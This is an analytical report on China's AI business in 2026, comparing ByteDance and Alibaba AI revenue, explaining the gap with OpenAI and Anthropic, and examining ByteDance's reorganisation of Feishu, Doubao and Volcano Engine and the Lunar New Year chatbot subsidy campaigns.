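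On the wide measure of AI revenue, Alibaba was already ahead of ByteDance before the autumn. Its AI-related products had annualized revenue of $7.3 billion in the quarter before ByteDance's announcement. China AI Map, using older data, listed them at about $4.9 billion in June. Semafor wrote on 31 July that ByteDance had the highest annual AI revenue projection among its peers, which was true of models but not of AI as a whole.

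ByteDance has not published an AI revenue figure that includes rented computing, so outsiders can make only a rough comparison on that wider measure, which favours Alibaba. Volcano Engine was aiming for about 23.5 billion yuan in 2025 from everything other than model access. Adding all of that to the $4 billion, including cloud services unrelated to AI, gives about 51 billion yuan, compared with Alibaba's 72 billion. ByteDance would match Alibaba only if the rest of Volcano Engine's business had nearly doubled in 2026, which is possible in this market, and all of that revenue counted as AI revenue.

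On the narrow measure of model access sales, ByteDance was still ahead in the latest figures, with $4 billion in July against Alibaba's $2.4 billion in August. Alibaba's year-end target of 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) would exceed ByteDance's July figure. To reach it from the August level, Alibaba's model revenue has to grow by about 16% a month, well below the 27% a month at which it appears to have grown over the summer. ByteDance's revenue has probably grown since July too, so without a newer figure, it will be unclear which company sells more model access even if Alibaba hits its target.

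### Volcano Engine's share of the cloud market

Volcano Engine prefers to cite its share of model access sold on China's public clouds, which its head, Tan Dai, put at 49.5% at its conference in June. 虎嗅 doesn't say who measured the share, but it was probably IDC, the research firm behind the earlier estimate of 46.4% for the same market.

The 49.5% is a share of the tokens that customers used in 2025. A token of cheap text counts as much as a token from an expensive model, so a seller with low prices will have a larger share of tokens than of revenue. The figure also predates Seedance 2.0, which has changed where Volcano Engine's revenue comes from.

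The market for model access was also small. Volcano Engine earned 1.5 billion yuan from it in 2025 on about 960 trillion tokens, or 1.6 yuan per million tokens. If its competitors charged the same, the whole market was worth around 3 billion yuan ($450 million). Alibaba earned four times that from AI-related products in a single quarter of 2026.

A count of tokens sold on public clouds leaves out spending by companies that rent chips and run a model themselves. It also leaves out models that developers install on customers' own machines, which made up most of Zhipu's business in 2025. It may also leave out what DeepSeek and other developers sell directly, depending on the definition of a public cloud.

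Alibaba also claims to lead, citing the research firm Omdia, which ranked it first in China's "AI cloud" market in 2025 with a 38.1% share. Judging by the name, that market probably includes computing infrastructure as well as models. The two companies can both be right, because Volcano Engine handled the most tokens while Alibaba had the largest share of a wider business that probably brings in far more money.

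### Why OpenAI and Anthropic earn ten times as much

In November, EconoTimes and other outlets reported that six Chinese companies had combined AI revenue of $11 billion a year, against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Yeni Akit's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketlerinin geliri ABD’li iki rakibinin onda biri düzeyinde* (2026), a story from Turkey's Anadolu Agency, describes both totals as estimates for September. Adding up the figures in Epoch AI's study gives the same totals, with ByteDance, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax as the six Chinese companies.

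Rhodium reached almost the same ratio three weeks earlier. But the two studies are not independent evidence about ByteDance, because both give the $4 billion figure that ByteDance had supplied to the press in July.

张 writes that the ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly reflect model access. EconoTimes uses a broader definition that includes cloud computing, but it fits Alibaba's figure no better than ByteDance's, because $2.4 billion is far too small to include Alibaba's cloud revenue.

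The American figures also overstate what the companies keep. OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, and Anthropic shares some of its revenue with Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder. Subtracting 20% from OpenAI's $40 billion would leave $32 billion, still eight times ByteDance's figure, so the gap is much too wide to be explained by accounting differences.

Epoch AI's evidence does not clearly support the common explanation that Chinese consumers do not pay for chatbots. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 were paying customers, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT that year. The services differ in price and audience size. A standard plan for MiniMax's video app costs as little as 55 yuan ($8) a month and Zhipu's chatbot subscription about 79 yuan ($12), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

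If 5% of Doubao's 382 million monthly users in June had paid for the cheapest plan, at 68 yuan a month, ByteDance would have earned roughly $2.3 billion a year from them. The same share of ChatGPT's 900 million or so weekly users, paying $20 a month, comes to nearly $11 billion. That difference is less than a tenth of the total gap between American and Chinese companies. Consumer habits also explain little about Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI largely because of its coding tools, according to The Decoder. Most of the gap must come from what businesses and software developers pay.

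Chinese developers lose revenue from selling access to their models because most of them publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and sell access to it. Epoch AI tracked one case. On 26 August, Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among companies that run the same model. Zhipu had 12 competitors there within a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of them cheaper. Its share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, and its daily volume dropped by 70% even though use of the model grew by 17%.

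OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its users probably care more about price than most. But Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek. Moonshot has tried to collect a share of what other companies earn from its models. Its licence for Kimi K3, released in July, requires any company that sells access to the model and has revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate commercial agreement. According to Reuters, Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 on their clouds. The licence may not stand up in court, because it is legally unsettled who, if anyone, owns the copyright in a model's weights.

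Open weights can explain why DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot earn so little relative to how much their models are used. Low prices and heavy free use of the Doubao app are probably a bigger reason for ByteDance, since studios that want the full version of Seedance have to buy it from Volcano Engine.

A shortage of computing power also holds back sales. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it didn't have enough chips to serve more customers. Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about 17% of the $800 billion it estimates for American data centres, and the gap was wider in 2025, when American companies invested about ten times as much, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026).

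Part of the gap also comes from what the studies count. LeadLeo Research Institute argues in Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* that Chinese companies earn their AI revenue mainly through cloud platforms, project contracts and the sale of computing, while foreign ones rely on subscriptions and direct payment for model access. If so, a comparison of model revenue misses more of the Chinese business than of the American. Replacing Alibaba's $2.4 billion with its $10.7 billion from AI-related products raises the Chinese total to about $19 billion, or 18% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. But a consistent comparison would also add the AI revenue of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds to the American total, which would widen the gap again.

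## What did the reorganisation of 30 July 2026 change?

Until 30 July, Xie Xin ran Feishu as a separate business unit. The app's designers and salespeople worked for him, and he reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. Customers kept the same app after the reorganisation, but its designers moved to Doubao and its salespeople to Volcano Engine, and Xie dropped two levels in the hierarchy.

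### Who moved where

ByteDance announced the reorganisation to its staff by email on the morning of 30 July. It combined the Doubao and Feishu product teams into a new Doubao product team under Zhao Qi, who already ran the Doubao app, and Xie began reporting to him. Feishu's marketing, sales and customer-service staff joined the new Creativity Service Platform under Tan Dai, the head of Volcano Engine. The platform sells access to ByteDance's models and subscriptions to software such as Feishu. Feishu's head of sales, Lin Chan, and its head of strategy and marketing, Shi Zhijun, now report to Tan, according to National Business Daily.

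The table shows the reporting lines before and after the change. Zhu Jun, listed as Zhao's superior, is in overall charge of AI products, according to 虎嗅.

| Team | Head | Reported to before | Reported to after | New organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao product | Zhao Qi | Zhu Jun | Zhu Jun | Doubao product team |
| Feishu product | Xie Xin | Liang Rubo | Zhao Qi | Doubao product team |
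| Feishu sales | Lin Chan | Probably Xie Xin | Tan Dai | Creativity Service Platform |
| Feishu strategy and marketing | Shi Zhijun | Probably Xie Xin | Tan Dai | Creativity Service Platform |
| Volcano Engine | Tan Dai | Not stated | Not stated | Creativity Service Platform |

Accounts differ on how much of Volcano Engine the platform contains. National Business Daily reported that Feishu's sales staff were joining the "corresponding" team at Volcano Engine, which would mean its sales team. Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026) and TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026) reported that they were joining the cloud unit itself. The first account fits the platform's duties better, because marketing, sales and customer service do not include running data centres. The difference may matter little in practice, since Tan heads Volcano Engine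 either way. Liang was still using the Volcano Engine name in September, according to 钛媒体's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后，将加大企业市场投入* (2026).

Feishu's engineers may have moved to Flow, the division that houses the Doubao app, but none of the coverage of the July plan confirms it. National Business Daily, Caixin and TechNode describe a product team and a sales team without mentioning Flow. "Product team" can mean the product managers alone or everyone who builds the product. National Business Daily reports that the plan covered the three businesses' product development, so some engineers probably changed departments. Flow may also no longer be the right name for the division they would have joined. *腾讯联手蚂蚁，投了前豆包PC端负责人* (程, 2026) uses Flow for the team that made Doubao in early 2024 but Spring for the product department that Zhao joined in September 2025. Spring could be a part of Flow or a newer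 name for it.

### Feishu is still a separate app

The reorganisation merged the Feishu (Lark) and Doubao product teams but kept the apps separate, although headlines often called it a merger of Feishu with Doubao. ByteDance said that Feishu's existing products and services would stay as they were, and repeated this to 钛媒体, according to *谢欣向下汇报，字节十年SaaS梦让位大模型*. Companies did not have to move their files and conversations from Feishu to Doubao, and people who used Doubao as a free chatbot did not need a Feishu account.

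ByteDance promised to keep Feishu running, but said in the same statement that the two teams would bring their products closer together for office work. They had already started: Feishu's product team had done much of the work on Doubao Enterprise Edition, a business version of the chatbot that some Feishu customers were testing at the time of the reorganisation. It worked inside Feishu and could answer questions using a company's own files.

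For a few weeks it was unclear what ByteDance would call the result. Many commentators assumed "Doubao Office", which ByteDance had not confirmed and some people online found childish, according to 虎嗅. ByteDance chose Doubao Work, which took over the Enterprise Edition's entry point in Feishu. According to *Caijing*, employees sign in with a Feishu account and decide whether to let the agent use what is stored there, and the agent can reach only what the employee is allowed to see. The need for this link suggests that Feishu and Doubao are still separate apps.

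### Xie Xin, Zhao Qi and Tan Dai

Xie had been at ByteDance for 12 years and had spent ten of them building Feishu. He reported first to the founder, Zhang Yiming, and then to Liang, who took over as chief executive in 2021. Since July, Zhao and Zhu Jun have stood between him and Liang, which puts him three levels below the chief executive, as an employee noted in a social media post quoted by 虎嗅. Feishu's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than double what it had been a year earlier, so poor sales cannot have been the reason for the change.

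By early December a rumour was circulating that Xie had left the company. ByteDance called it inaccurate, and Xie called it fake news in a post to his WeChat contacts, according to 虎嗅. He therefore seems to have stayed on under Zhao at least until then.

Qi Junyuan, a senior person at Feishu who had reported to Xie, moved to Doubao before him, in January 2024. Qi left ByteDance in November 2025, two months after Zhao became his boss. His new company, Today AI, makes a personal assistant and had raised $200 million by October 2026 from investors including Tencent.

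Zhao has a doctorate in computer science from Peking University but went into product management. Before ByteDance he worked at Douban, a book and film review site; Wandoujia, an app store; and Chelaile, an app that shows when buses will arrive. He joined ByteDance in 2017 and was soon running the department that finds new users for all its apps. The job came with the largest advertising budget in the company, and colleagues called him the best at spending money on the Chinese internet, according to a profile published by 凤凰网. In 2021 he took over Pangle, ByteDance's advertising network, after its head left. A year later he moved to human resources, where he looked after the AI teams until he took over Doubao.

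Doubao grew very fast under Zhao, but it had passed 100 million monthly users months before he arrived. The profile therefore gives him too much credit when it says he raised the number from under 100 million to 382 million in a year.

A more serious doubt in the profile is whether Zhao, who made his name with consumer apps, can succeed with Feishu. Companies that pay for office software care about service, customisation and whether the product is worth renewing, and an advertising budget does little to help with these. The profile somewhat overstates his inexperience, because an advertising network also has business customers. The new structure also leaves much of this work to Tan, whose staff sell Feishu and look after its customers. But Zhao's team decides what Feishu and Doubao can do, and Tan's staff will struggle to keep customers if the product no longer suits them.

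Feishu adds fairly little to the revenue Tan is responsible for. Its 2025 subscriptions were worth only about a fifth of what Volcano Engine hoped to earn from model access in 2026. Its customers probably matter more to him, since a company that already pays for Feishu is an obvious buyer for an agent or a model.

Staff saw the new structure on 6 August, at ByteDance's second company-wide meeting of the year. Zhao and Tan took part, along with Liang, TikTok's chief executive Shou Chew, and the heads of e-commerce and advertising. 虎嗅's list of the executives does not include Xie. According to an article on 凤凰网, one employee found Zhao's presence surprising but understandable, given how much the company now cares about AI. The article calls the July change ByteDance's largest reorganisation of its business-customer operations since it set up the six units in 2021.

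### TRAE and Coze join Doubao

Zhao's team grew again within a month. *Caijing*, citing 36Kr, reported on 25 August that ByteDance had moved the teams behind TRAE and Coze into Doubao just before the launch of Doubao Work. Their product and operations staff now report to Zhao.

TRAE began as an AI code editor meant to compete with the American product Cursor. ByteDance later added TRAE Work, an agent for all kinds of office workers. Coze started in 2023 as a tool for building chatbots without writing code, and its third version, released in 2026, lets teams work together with AI. Counting Doubao Enterprise Edition, ByteDance had at least three AI products for office work, made by different teams. An agent developer quoted by 虎嗅 in July thought TRAE's code editor was very good by Chinese standards and TRAE Work only average, and said the products would be in an awkward position if ByteDance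 did not combine them.

ByteDance is merging the features of TRAE Work and Coze with Doubao's tools for work, while the code editor and a command-line version continue as coding products under the Doubao brand. ByteDance said existing users would keep what they were entitled to but, unlike with Feishu, it did not promise that the products would stay unchanged. "Merged into Doubao" therefore describes Coze and TRAE Work much better than it describes Feishu.

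Several people left these businesses in the autumn. On 13 November 钛媒体 relayed a report that Zhang Xin, a vice president of Volcano Engine, was about to leave. Zhang had joined ByteDance in 2020, when it bought Caicloud, the cloud-software company he had founded. 虎嗅 also mentions departures from the TRAE team in the second half of the year. It is unclear whether any of these departures were related to the reorganisation.

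### The letter of 8 December

On 8 December Liang announced another reorganisation, which affected much more of the company. 凤凰网 published the text of his letter to staff that evening. Yicai reported the main changes within minutes, and National Business Daily about an hour later. Both said they had learned of the changes that day. Their accounts match the text on nearly every point, so the letter is almost certainly genuine.

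Liang's letter contrasted two ways of organising a company. In a business unit, one person is responsible for a product from design to sale, as Xie was for Feishu. In a functional organisation, one person is responsible for one kind of work, such as engineering or sales, across many products. Liang wrote that ByteDance had organised its core business by function in its early years, had made compromises as it expanded, and now needed to return to organising by function. The July reorganisation had already done this to Feishu, which the letter does not discuss, by putting its design under the head of another product and its sales under someone who also sells models.

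In December Liang applied the idea to ByteDance's apps for video, news and fiction. Douyin, TikTok, the news app Toutiao and the others now share one head of product strategy, one of engineering and one of algorithms. But the product teams of Douyin and TikTok still report to Zhang Lidong, the chairman of ByteDance's main Beijing company, and to Shou Chew. They report only secondarily (a "dotted line") to Zhi Ying, the new head of product strategy. Zhi also took over CapCut, whose team created the image and video app Dreamina, so ByteDance is not grouping all of its AI products with Doubao.

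Two of the changes directly concern the AI business. Liang, the chief executive, became head of the model department at Seed, where Wu Yonghui, Zhu Wenjia and seven others now report to him. Wu already reported to Liang, so the main change is that Liang now runs the department himself. The head of the Creativity Service Platform also now reports directly to Liang, with secondary reporting lines to Zhang Lidong and Shou Chew.

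Sources disagree on who that head is. The text of the letter on 凤凰网 names Xiao Mo, while Yicai and National Business Daily name Tan Dai. Xiao Mo is probably Tan under another name. The letter and National Business Daily give identical reporting lines, and neither newspaper mentions a successor to Tan, though replacing him four months after he got the job would have been major news. The letter also tags people much as an office chat tool would, with some names in forms a newspaper would not use, such as "Yonghui Wu" for Wu Yonghui, so Tan may have a different display name inside the company. This is a guess, and a mistake in the reposted text would also explain the mismatch. Either way, the evidence that Tan kept his post is much stronger than the evidence that he lost it.

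National Business Daily presents Tan's direct reporting line to Liang as new, so he must have reported to somebody else before, and the change was a promotion of sorts. The letter gives Zhao Qi no new role, and neither newspaper reports one, so he presumably still runs the combined product team under Zhu Jun. If so, Xie Xin, who built Feishu, is now three steps below the chief executive, one more than Lin Chan, who sells it.

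## Why did ByteDance break up Feishu?

ByteDance wanted a single AI agent for office work and a single sales force to sell it, and it chose Doubao rather than Feishu to lead. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, has said most of this. Commentators add that the company was reacting to Tencent and Alibaba, that it needed paying customers to help cover its computing costs, and that it trusts AI leaders more than veterans. The first two explanations are plausible, though nobody at ByteDance has confirmed them, and the third has little evidence. Feishu was growing faster than ever, so poor sales cannot be the reason.

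### ByteDance's own reasons

ByteDance gave only general reasons for the change on 30 July. It said it wanted Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine to coordinate better on productivity tools for businesses, according to Caixin Global. It also said the new Creativity Service Platform would pool its staff's ability to serve business customers and better meet their AI needs, 凤凰网 reported.

At the staff meeting on 6 August, Liang said that AI for work had advanced faster than ByteDance expected and that selling to businesses now mattered more, according to 凤凰网. As evidence, he said that over nine in ten of Feishu's new customers also bought its AI products. That suggests companies choosing office software now want AI with it, but it doesn't show how much they spend on the AI or whether Feishu's older customers want it too.

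虎嗅 presented the meeting as a shift in ByteDance's AI strategy from consumers to businesses. Liang's reported words were milder, and he listed Doubao's strength among consumers as one of the successes of the first half of the year. At the start of 2026, ByteDance had named Doubao and Dola, its AI assistant for users abroad, as its two main priorities for the year.

Liang also told staff that ByteDance should have a "thick trunk", meaning it should concentrate on a few large, closely related businesses. He named AI, information platforms and transaction services. A trunk business has to be big enough to help the smaller ones around it grow. Douyin does this for e-commerce and local services, and Liang hopes Doubao will become a trunk as well, according to 新浪财经's *字节跳动整合豆包、飞书与火山引擎，AI业务重点转向ToB生产* (2026). This probably explains Feishu's new position better than the talk of coordination does,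 because an office app that runs on Doubao's models is an obvious business for Doubao to help grow.

Liang made his fullest argument at Feishu's annual conference on 15 September. According to DoNews, he said that agents became good enough to use at the end of 2025. He argued that an agent has to work with people, other agents and the tools around it, and that its abilities depend on the model behind it. He said ByteDance had combined the three businesses because agents, models and the place where people work have to be closely joined.

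He also compared Feishu with Microsoft's office software. Office software was a core use of computers from the start, he said, and Microsoft's had done well through each change in technology, from Office to Office 365 to Teams. He said its market position was even more secure than that of operating systems. He counts AI as the fourth great change in 50 years, after the personal computer, the web and the mobile internet. Microsoft's history is a good reason for ByteDance to own office software, but it does not explain why the team that makes it should report to the head of a chatbot.

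### Why an office agent needs Feishu

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to prepare a customer's contract renewal. The agent has to find last year's contract, read the customer's complaints in a group chat, look up the agreed discount in a spreadsheet, and send a draft to whoever approves such contracts. A chatbot with no access to the company's files can write a letter, but the manager would still have to do most of the work, which is finding the facts and pasting them in.

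Feishu holds nearly everything this agent needs. 钛媒体's *字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化* (2026) lists messages, documents, meetings, knowledge bases, spreadsheets, the organisation chart and access permissions. Permissions matter because an agent that ignored them could tell a junior employee what everyone else earns. Volcano Engine supplies the models, the computing power and the software that agents run on.

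Before agents, the two businesses had much less reason to merge. They could refer customers to each other, but a company could use Feishu without renting Volcano Engine's computers. In 2020, Alibaba tried to combine its cloud with DingTalk, its counterpart to Feishu. 钛媒体 reports that some people in the industry later thought Alibaba had moved too early, because neither product really needed the other.

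An agent's need for access to Feishu does not fully explain the merger, because ByteDance could have provided that access without merging any teams. Feishu had already worked with OpenClaw, an outside agent, in early 2026. In March, Feishu let agents use 247 of its functions through text commands, and by September the number had grown to 767, according to 董. Doubao and Feishu had also begun to connect before the merger. About a month before it, Doubao users could already add their Feishu contacts, as 虎嗅 noted, and the paid version of Doubao launched on 24 June included some of Feishu's features.

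A merger does make it easier to settle disputes. While Feishu was independent, its managers could put their own customers' requests ahead of Doubao's, and only Liang could overrule them. Now Zhao Qi, who runs the combined product team, can decide. By mid-September Feishu and the new office agent, Doubao Work, shared an account system, according to 财新网's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026). That was quick, but the merger may be only part of the reason, because Feishu's team had been working on the agent's predecessor before July.

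An agent's needs don't determine who should be in charge, either. When Alibaba combined its own office agents in July, it put DingTalk's chief executive in charge of the product and its cloud unit in charge of sales, according to 虎嗅. ByteDance divided the work the same way but put the head of its chatbot over the head of its office software. Liang's plan to make Doubao a trunk business would explain that choice.

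### Overlapping salespeople and products

Feishu's salespeople sold subscriptions, Volcano Engine's sold computing and access to models, and both called on many of the same companies. Doubao had almost no business sales staff of its own. A company that wanted an agent in Feishu that ran on a Doubao model might have to deal with two sales teams and two support desks. 虎嗅 argues that this confused customers and made them more expensive to win.

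Both 虎嗅 and 钛媒体 describe the overlap, but neither reports how many customers the two businesses shared or how much the duplication cost. The overlap is still one of the better-supported explanations, because ByteDance set up the Creativity Service Platform for this joint selling. ByteDance also had a model to follow, since Volcano Engine was already selling the business versions of TRAE and Coze, which other teams developed.

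Volcano Engine had another reason to want Feishu's customers. 虎嗅 estimates Volcano Engine's total 2025 revenue at about 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion), half of Tencent Cloud's and a fifth of Alibaba Cloud's. If that is right, the company missed its target of more than 25 billion yuan. 虎嗅 also considers Volcano Engine's basic cloud infrastructure weaker than both rivals', which makes it harder to keep large companies. Customers who come only for cheap models can leave when a competitor cuts prices. A company that keeps its files and conversations in Feishu is much less likely to leave, and every agent it runs there on a Doubao model uses tokens that Volcano Engine can charge for.

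The products overlapped too. Doubao was moving from light office tasks towards heavier ones, Feishu was developing an AI product called aily, and TRAE Work was expanding from programming into general office work. 虎嗅 reported at the end of July that accounts, data and features did not carry over between them, so an employee might have to install several programs. None could handle a whole job, because Doubao had no tools for working with colleagues and Feishu's AI was of little use outside Feishu. This explanation rests on products that people could try themselves, and ByteDance acted on the same problem in August by moving the TRAE and Coze teams into Doubao.

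虎嗅's related claim that breaking up Feishu removed a layer of decision-making is less convincing, because Feishu's product team is now further from Liang and a decision that needs his approval has more levels to pass through. The merger did reduce the number of independent units that have to agree with one another. 虎嗅 writes that the breakup fits Liang's campaign against the slowness of a company with over 100,000 employees. His 29 June letter to staff also made staying close to front-line work a separate leadership principle, which 虎嗅 reads as aimed at detached managers and slow approvals.

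### Pressure from rivals

Many commentators think ByteDance broke up Feishu because it was falling behind. Tencent's WorkBuddy was China's most visited desktop office agent in June, well ahead of ByteDance's TRAE. Tencent and Alibaba had also each combined their own competing agents in the ten days before ByteDance's announcement. 赵 concluded that ByteDance could not afford to wait.

虎嗅 gives the most detailed version of this argument. Companies used to buy office software to help employees work together more easily, and Feishu was very good at that. Now they increasingly want software that finishes the work itself. Feishu did well when OpenClaw became popular at the start of the year, but within six months WorkBuddy had taken the lead. In 虎嗅's view, Feishu could only keep adding AI to an office suite, while customers were moving to products designed around an agent from the beginning.

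WorkBuddy's lead is documented, but we can only guess how it affected ByteDance's decision. According to a Wallstreetcn column republished by 凤凰网, it is unclear whether Tencent and Alibaba provoked the merger. Tencent's reorganisation on 20 July cannot have started the work, because ByteDance had put Feishu features into Doubao in June and Feishu's team had already built much of a business version. But WorkBuddy's rapid growth since its launch in March could well have made ByteDance move faster.

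Other explanations cite the example of Western AI companies. On 10 July, OpenAI released a desktop version of ChatGPT that combined chat, office work and its coding tool, Codex. Google and Anthropic had also been adding specialised products to their chatbots. 虎嗅 argues that ByteDance was following OpenAI, and notes that the number of Codex users had grown more than sevenfold in five months. Most of those five months came before the new desktop version, so the growth is weak evidence for putting everything in one app, but ByteDance may still have found OpenAI's example persuasive.

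### The need for paying customers

Consumers use Doubao heavily and mostly pay nothing, and agents make this problem worse. ByteDance's net profit reportedly fell by more than 70% in 2025, largely because of its AI spending, and it has raised its planned 2026 spending on AI infrastructure to over 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion). People in the industry told 赵 that these costs were creating considerable pressure inside the company. Feishu's customers, by contrast, were used to paying, so they were the natural buyers for a Doubao office agent.

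Feishu's 2025 subscriptions were worth about 1.5% of the planned infrastructure spending, so its existing revenue makes little difference. Nor was Feishu clearly profitable. *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟”* (丁, 2026) cites *Caijing* as reporting that Feishu still did not cover its costs once computing and marketing were included. Commentators who contrast a money-losing chatbot with a healthy office business therefore overstate the difference. The merger can help with computing costs only if Feishu's customers start buying much more AI.

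虎嗅's account of the August meeting is the closest thing to support from the company. It describes ByteDance as unworried about long-term returns from AI but insistent on revenue, and says that model sales and Doubao subscriptions must eventually bring in more cash than they use. It does not quote Liang on this point or connect it to Feishu. ByteDance does need the income, and that need probably played some part in the breakup, but nobody has shown that it was the deciding reason.

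### Did Xie Xin lose out to a new kind of leader?

A 虎嗅 commentary published the day after the announcement argued that Feishu's founder-manager, Xie Xin, lost his position despite excellent results because large technology companies now trust young, "AI-native" leaders more than veterans who are good at winning traffic and making money from it. Another 虎嗅 article summed up Liang's attitude as allowing no exemptions for seniority. The wording in both articles is the writers' own, and no report attributes similar statements to Liang.

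The two men's careers don't fit the theory well. Zhao became known for his work in user growth and advertising, the kind of experience the commentary calls outdated, and he had been running Doubao for only ten months. Xie is a product specialist, and 钛媒体 sees his move as a way to apply what he learned at Feishu to an office agent. Zhao most likely got the larger job because he already ran the product Liang had chosen to prioritize.

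An employee told 凤凰网 that when someone who had been with the company since its founder's time had to report to Zhao, it showed how important AI was to ByteDance. This simpler reading explains the new ranking of the businesses without assuming that Liang thought less of Xie.

The 虎嗅 commentary also links Xie's demotion to a new deadline that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly set for developing the company's basic models. It concludes that Feishu had to become a vehicle for Doubao by that deadline. But 赵, whose report it cites, wrote only that Zhang had given the model researchers a new deadline, and did not connect it to Feishu.

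### The case for leaving Feishu alone

By the published figures, Feishu was doing very well as an independent business. Its annual recurring revenue passed 3 billion yuan in 2025 and in the second quarter of 2026 was more than double that of a year earlier, according to *Caijing*. 赵 reported that some people in the industry thought Feishu could become China's largest seller of workplace collaboration software by revenue before the end of the year. Xie said in September that Feishu was growing faster than ever, according to *梁汝波现身！飞书8.0正式发布，上半年ARR增长为去年同期2.5倍* (李, 2026).

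The "2.5 times" in that headline compares growth rates rather than amounts of revenue. According to 钛媒体's *飞书发布8.0及团队智能体豆包工作伙伴* (2026), Feishu's recurring revenue grew 2.5 times as fast in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. If growth in the first half of 2026 was around 100%, the rate a year earlier was around 40%. At that earlier rate, recurring revenue of 3 billion yuan at the end of 2025 implies about 2.5 billion in the middle of that year, and doubling that gives roughly 5 billion (about $735 million) by June 2026. This is a rough estimate, since ByteDance has not published the revenue figure. The number of small and medium-sized customers also rose by 70% in a year.

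虎嗅 called Feishu a business with slowing growth and declining strategic value. The claim about growth may have been fair for earlier years, but these numbers show it was wrong for 2026. ByteDance announced the figures at an event promoting the combined business, but they cover January to June, before the merger, when Xie still ran both Feishu's product and its sales team.

Feishu also lost a great deal in the merger. Liang once told staff that ByteDance would invest at least as much in research and development for Feishu and Volcano Engine as for Douyin and TikTok, according to 虎嗅. Feishu now shares a product team with an app that has hundreds of millions of users. If both need the same engineers, Zhao decides which gets them, and Xie can no longer appeal directly to Liang. Ordinary employees may have benefited more than their managers, since 虎嗅 suggests that Feishu's product staff can now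 receive "Doubao shares" and work in the most important part of the company.

Over nine in ten new customers buy Feishu's AI products, which depend on Doubao's models. Supporters of the merger can argue that Feishu was growing because of Doubao and would grow faster if the two were closer. Opponents can reply that Feishu was already selling Doubao's technology very successfully without being part of Doubao. The argument can't be settled without knowing how much of Feishu's growth came from AI and how much from ordinary subscriptions, which ByteDance has not said.

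### Liang's reply

Liang first attended Feishu's annual conference in September 2026. 董 reports that Liang used his appearance to answer the claim that ByteDance was sidelining Feishu, and that observers also saw a good sign in the event's title, which named Feishu before Doubao Work.

His reported remarks do not address the reorganisation very directly. He recalled leading the technical work when Feishu began and how long ByteDance had worked on it before releasing it. According to 李, he said the company had always considered office collaboration systems vital, and he promised more resources for the business market as a whole. He was more cautious about Feishu's future, saying "We also hope that Lark can fully seize the opportunities" of the AI era, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026).

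This responds well to fears that ByteDance would neglect the app or shut it down, but less well to the complaint that Feishu had lost its standing inside the company, because Liang did not offer to restore its independence or promise it its own budget. Xie was also on stage to launch version 8.0, and Li still called him Feishu's chief executive.

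## Why are China's technology giants turning from free users to paying businesses?

Around the Lunar New Year of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent spent at least 5 billion yuan (over $700 million) to win users for their free chatbots. The spending attracted users, but few pay, and every question uses computing power that the companies have to buy. By August all three were putting their effort into office agents, hoping employers would pay for them.

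### The holiday giveaway

Alibaba spent the most, setting aside 3 billion yuan for its chatbot, Qwen, three times Tencent's budget and six times Baidu's, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). Much of it went on vouchers worth 25 yuan ($3.60). Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan in cash through its chatbot, Yuanbao. ByteDance, which had already paid for its partnership with the Spring Festival Gala, gave Doubao users cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan and a chance at 100,000 prizes, including humanoid robots, drones and electric cars, according to The Information's *China's AI Giveaway War* (2026).

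More than 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features between 6 and 17 February, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). If Alibaba spent its whole budget on them, it spent about 23 yuan on each, roughly the value of one voucher. On the second day of the campaign, Qwen had 73.5 million daily users, almost as many as Doubao's 78.7 million. The giveaways also reached people who had been slow to try AI. Nearly half of the orders placed through Qwen came from county-level towns, and 49% of participants in Yuanbao's giveaway lived in smaller cities. On 14 February, the market regulator summoned seven large internet companies and warned them against "excessive competition".

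The table compares the three largest campaigns. The peaks come from Lv's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026), and the earlier figures for Qwen and Yuanbao come from Caixin's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). For Doubao, the Asia Society gives 163 million monthly users before the holiday, well below the 227 million Caixin reported for December.

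| App | Campaign | Monthly users before | Peak daily users | Monthly users in June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao | 1 billion yuan for the Gala, plus prizes | 163 or 227 million | 145 million | 382 million |
| Qwen | 3 billion yuan | Over 30 million | 73.5 million | 167 million |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 33 million (September 2025) | 40.5 million | About 50 million |

Lv writes that the traffic faded almost as quickly as it had arrived, and that far fewer users stayed than the companies had hoped. This seems right for the daily peaks but too pessimistic for monthly use. QuestMobile counted 166 million monthly users for Qwen in March, according to DoNews' *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026), and 167 million in June. Alibaba therefore kept a large audience, although it stopped growing and many people probably opened the app less often. The campaign doesn't explain all of Qwen's gain either,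 because Alibaba had renamed the app only in November and it was already growing.

### Why the users did not become income

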